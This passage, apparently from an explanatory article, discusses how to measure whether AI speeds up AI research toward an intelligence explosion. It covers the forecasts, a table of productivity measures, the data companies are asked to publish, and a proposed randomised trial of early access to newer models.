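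The result still counts against the more cautious forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Measuring the missing term

The condition for an intelligence explosion depends on how research effort responds to a small improvement in AI capability. Measuring this requires comparing the research progress of two groups with the same staff and compute, one of which uses a slightly better model. Almost nobody has made this comparison, and most studies instead compare people who have AI with people who don't.

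| Measure | What it records now | What it would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Time per task, with and without AI | Research progress of similar teams with an older and a newer model |
| Surveys | People's estimates of their own output | Managers' estimates of a whole team's progress with each new model |
| Merged code and pull requests | Amount of an intermediate product | How much the code improves algorithmic efficiency |
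| Share of work that AI leads | How people and AI divide the tasks | Human hours saved, and what people achieve in those hours |
| Pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined effect of everything a company does | Growth in staff, experiments and training compute over the same period |

Some newer measures improve on counting lines of code. Epoch AI, for example, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of working days, a developer's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. The method relies on AI's judgment, though, and doesn't show whether the changes were worth making.

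Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the following information, which they think companies could share without great difficulty:

- The training compute of models since 2024, which outsiders need to estimate how fast algorithms are improving.
- The number of researchers and engineers, separately and by seniority.
- Spending on experiments and on inference for research, by area and over time.
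- Total research spending, with a price index that allows for chips getting cheaper while wages do not.
- The share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well AI does on real training problems as companies spend more on it.
- Spending on data.

To measure the missing term, they would like a randomised trial of extra capability. A company could run one by giving a new model to some research teams a few weeks before the others. If the loop is strong enough, the effect should not be hard to see, because at the threshold a model that scores five points more would roughly double a team's research effort.
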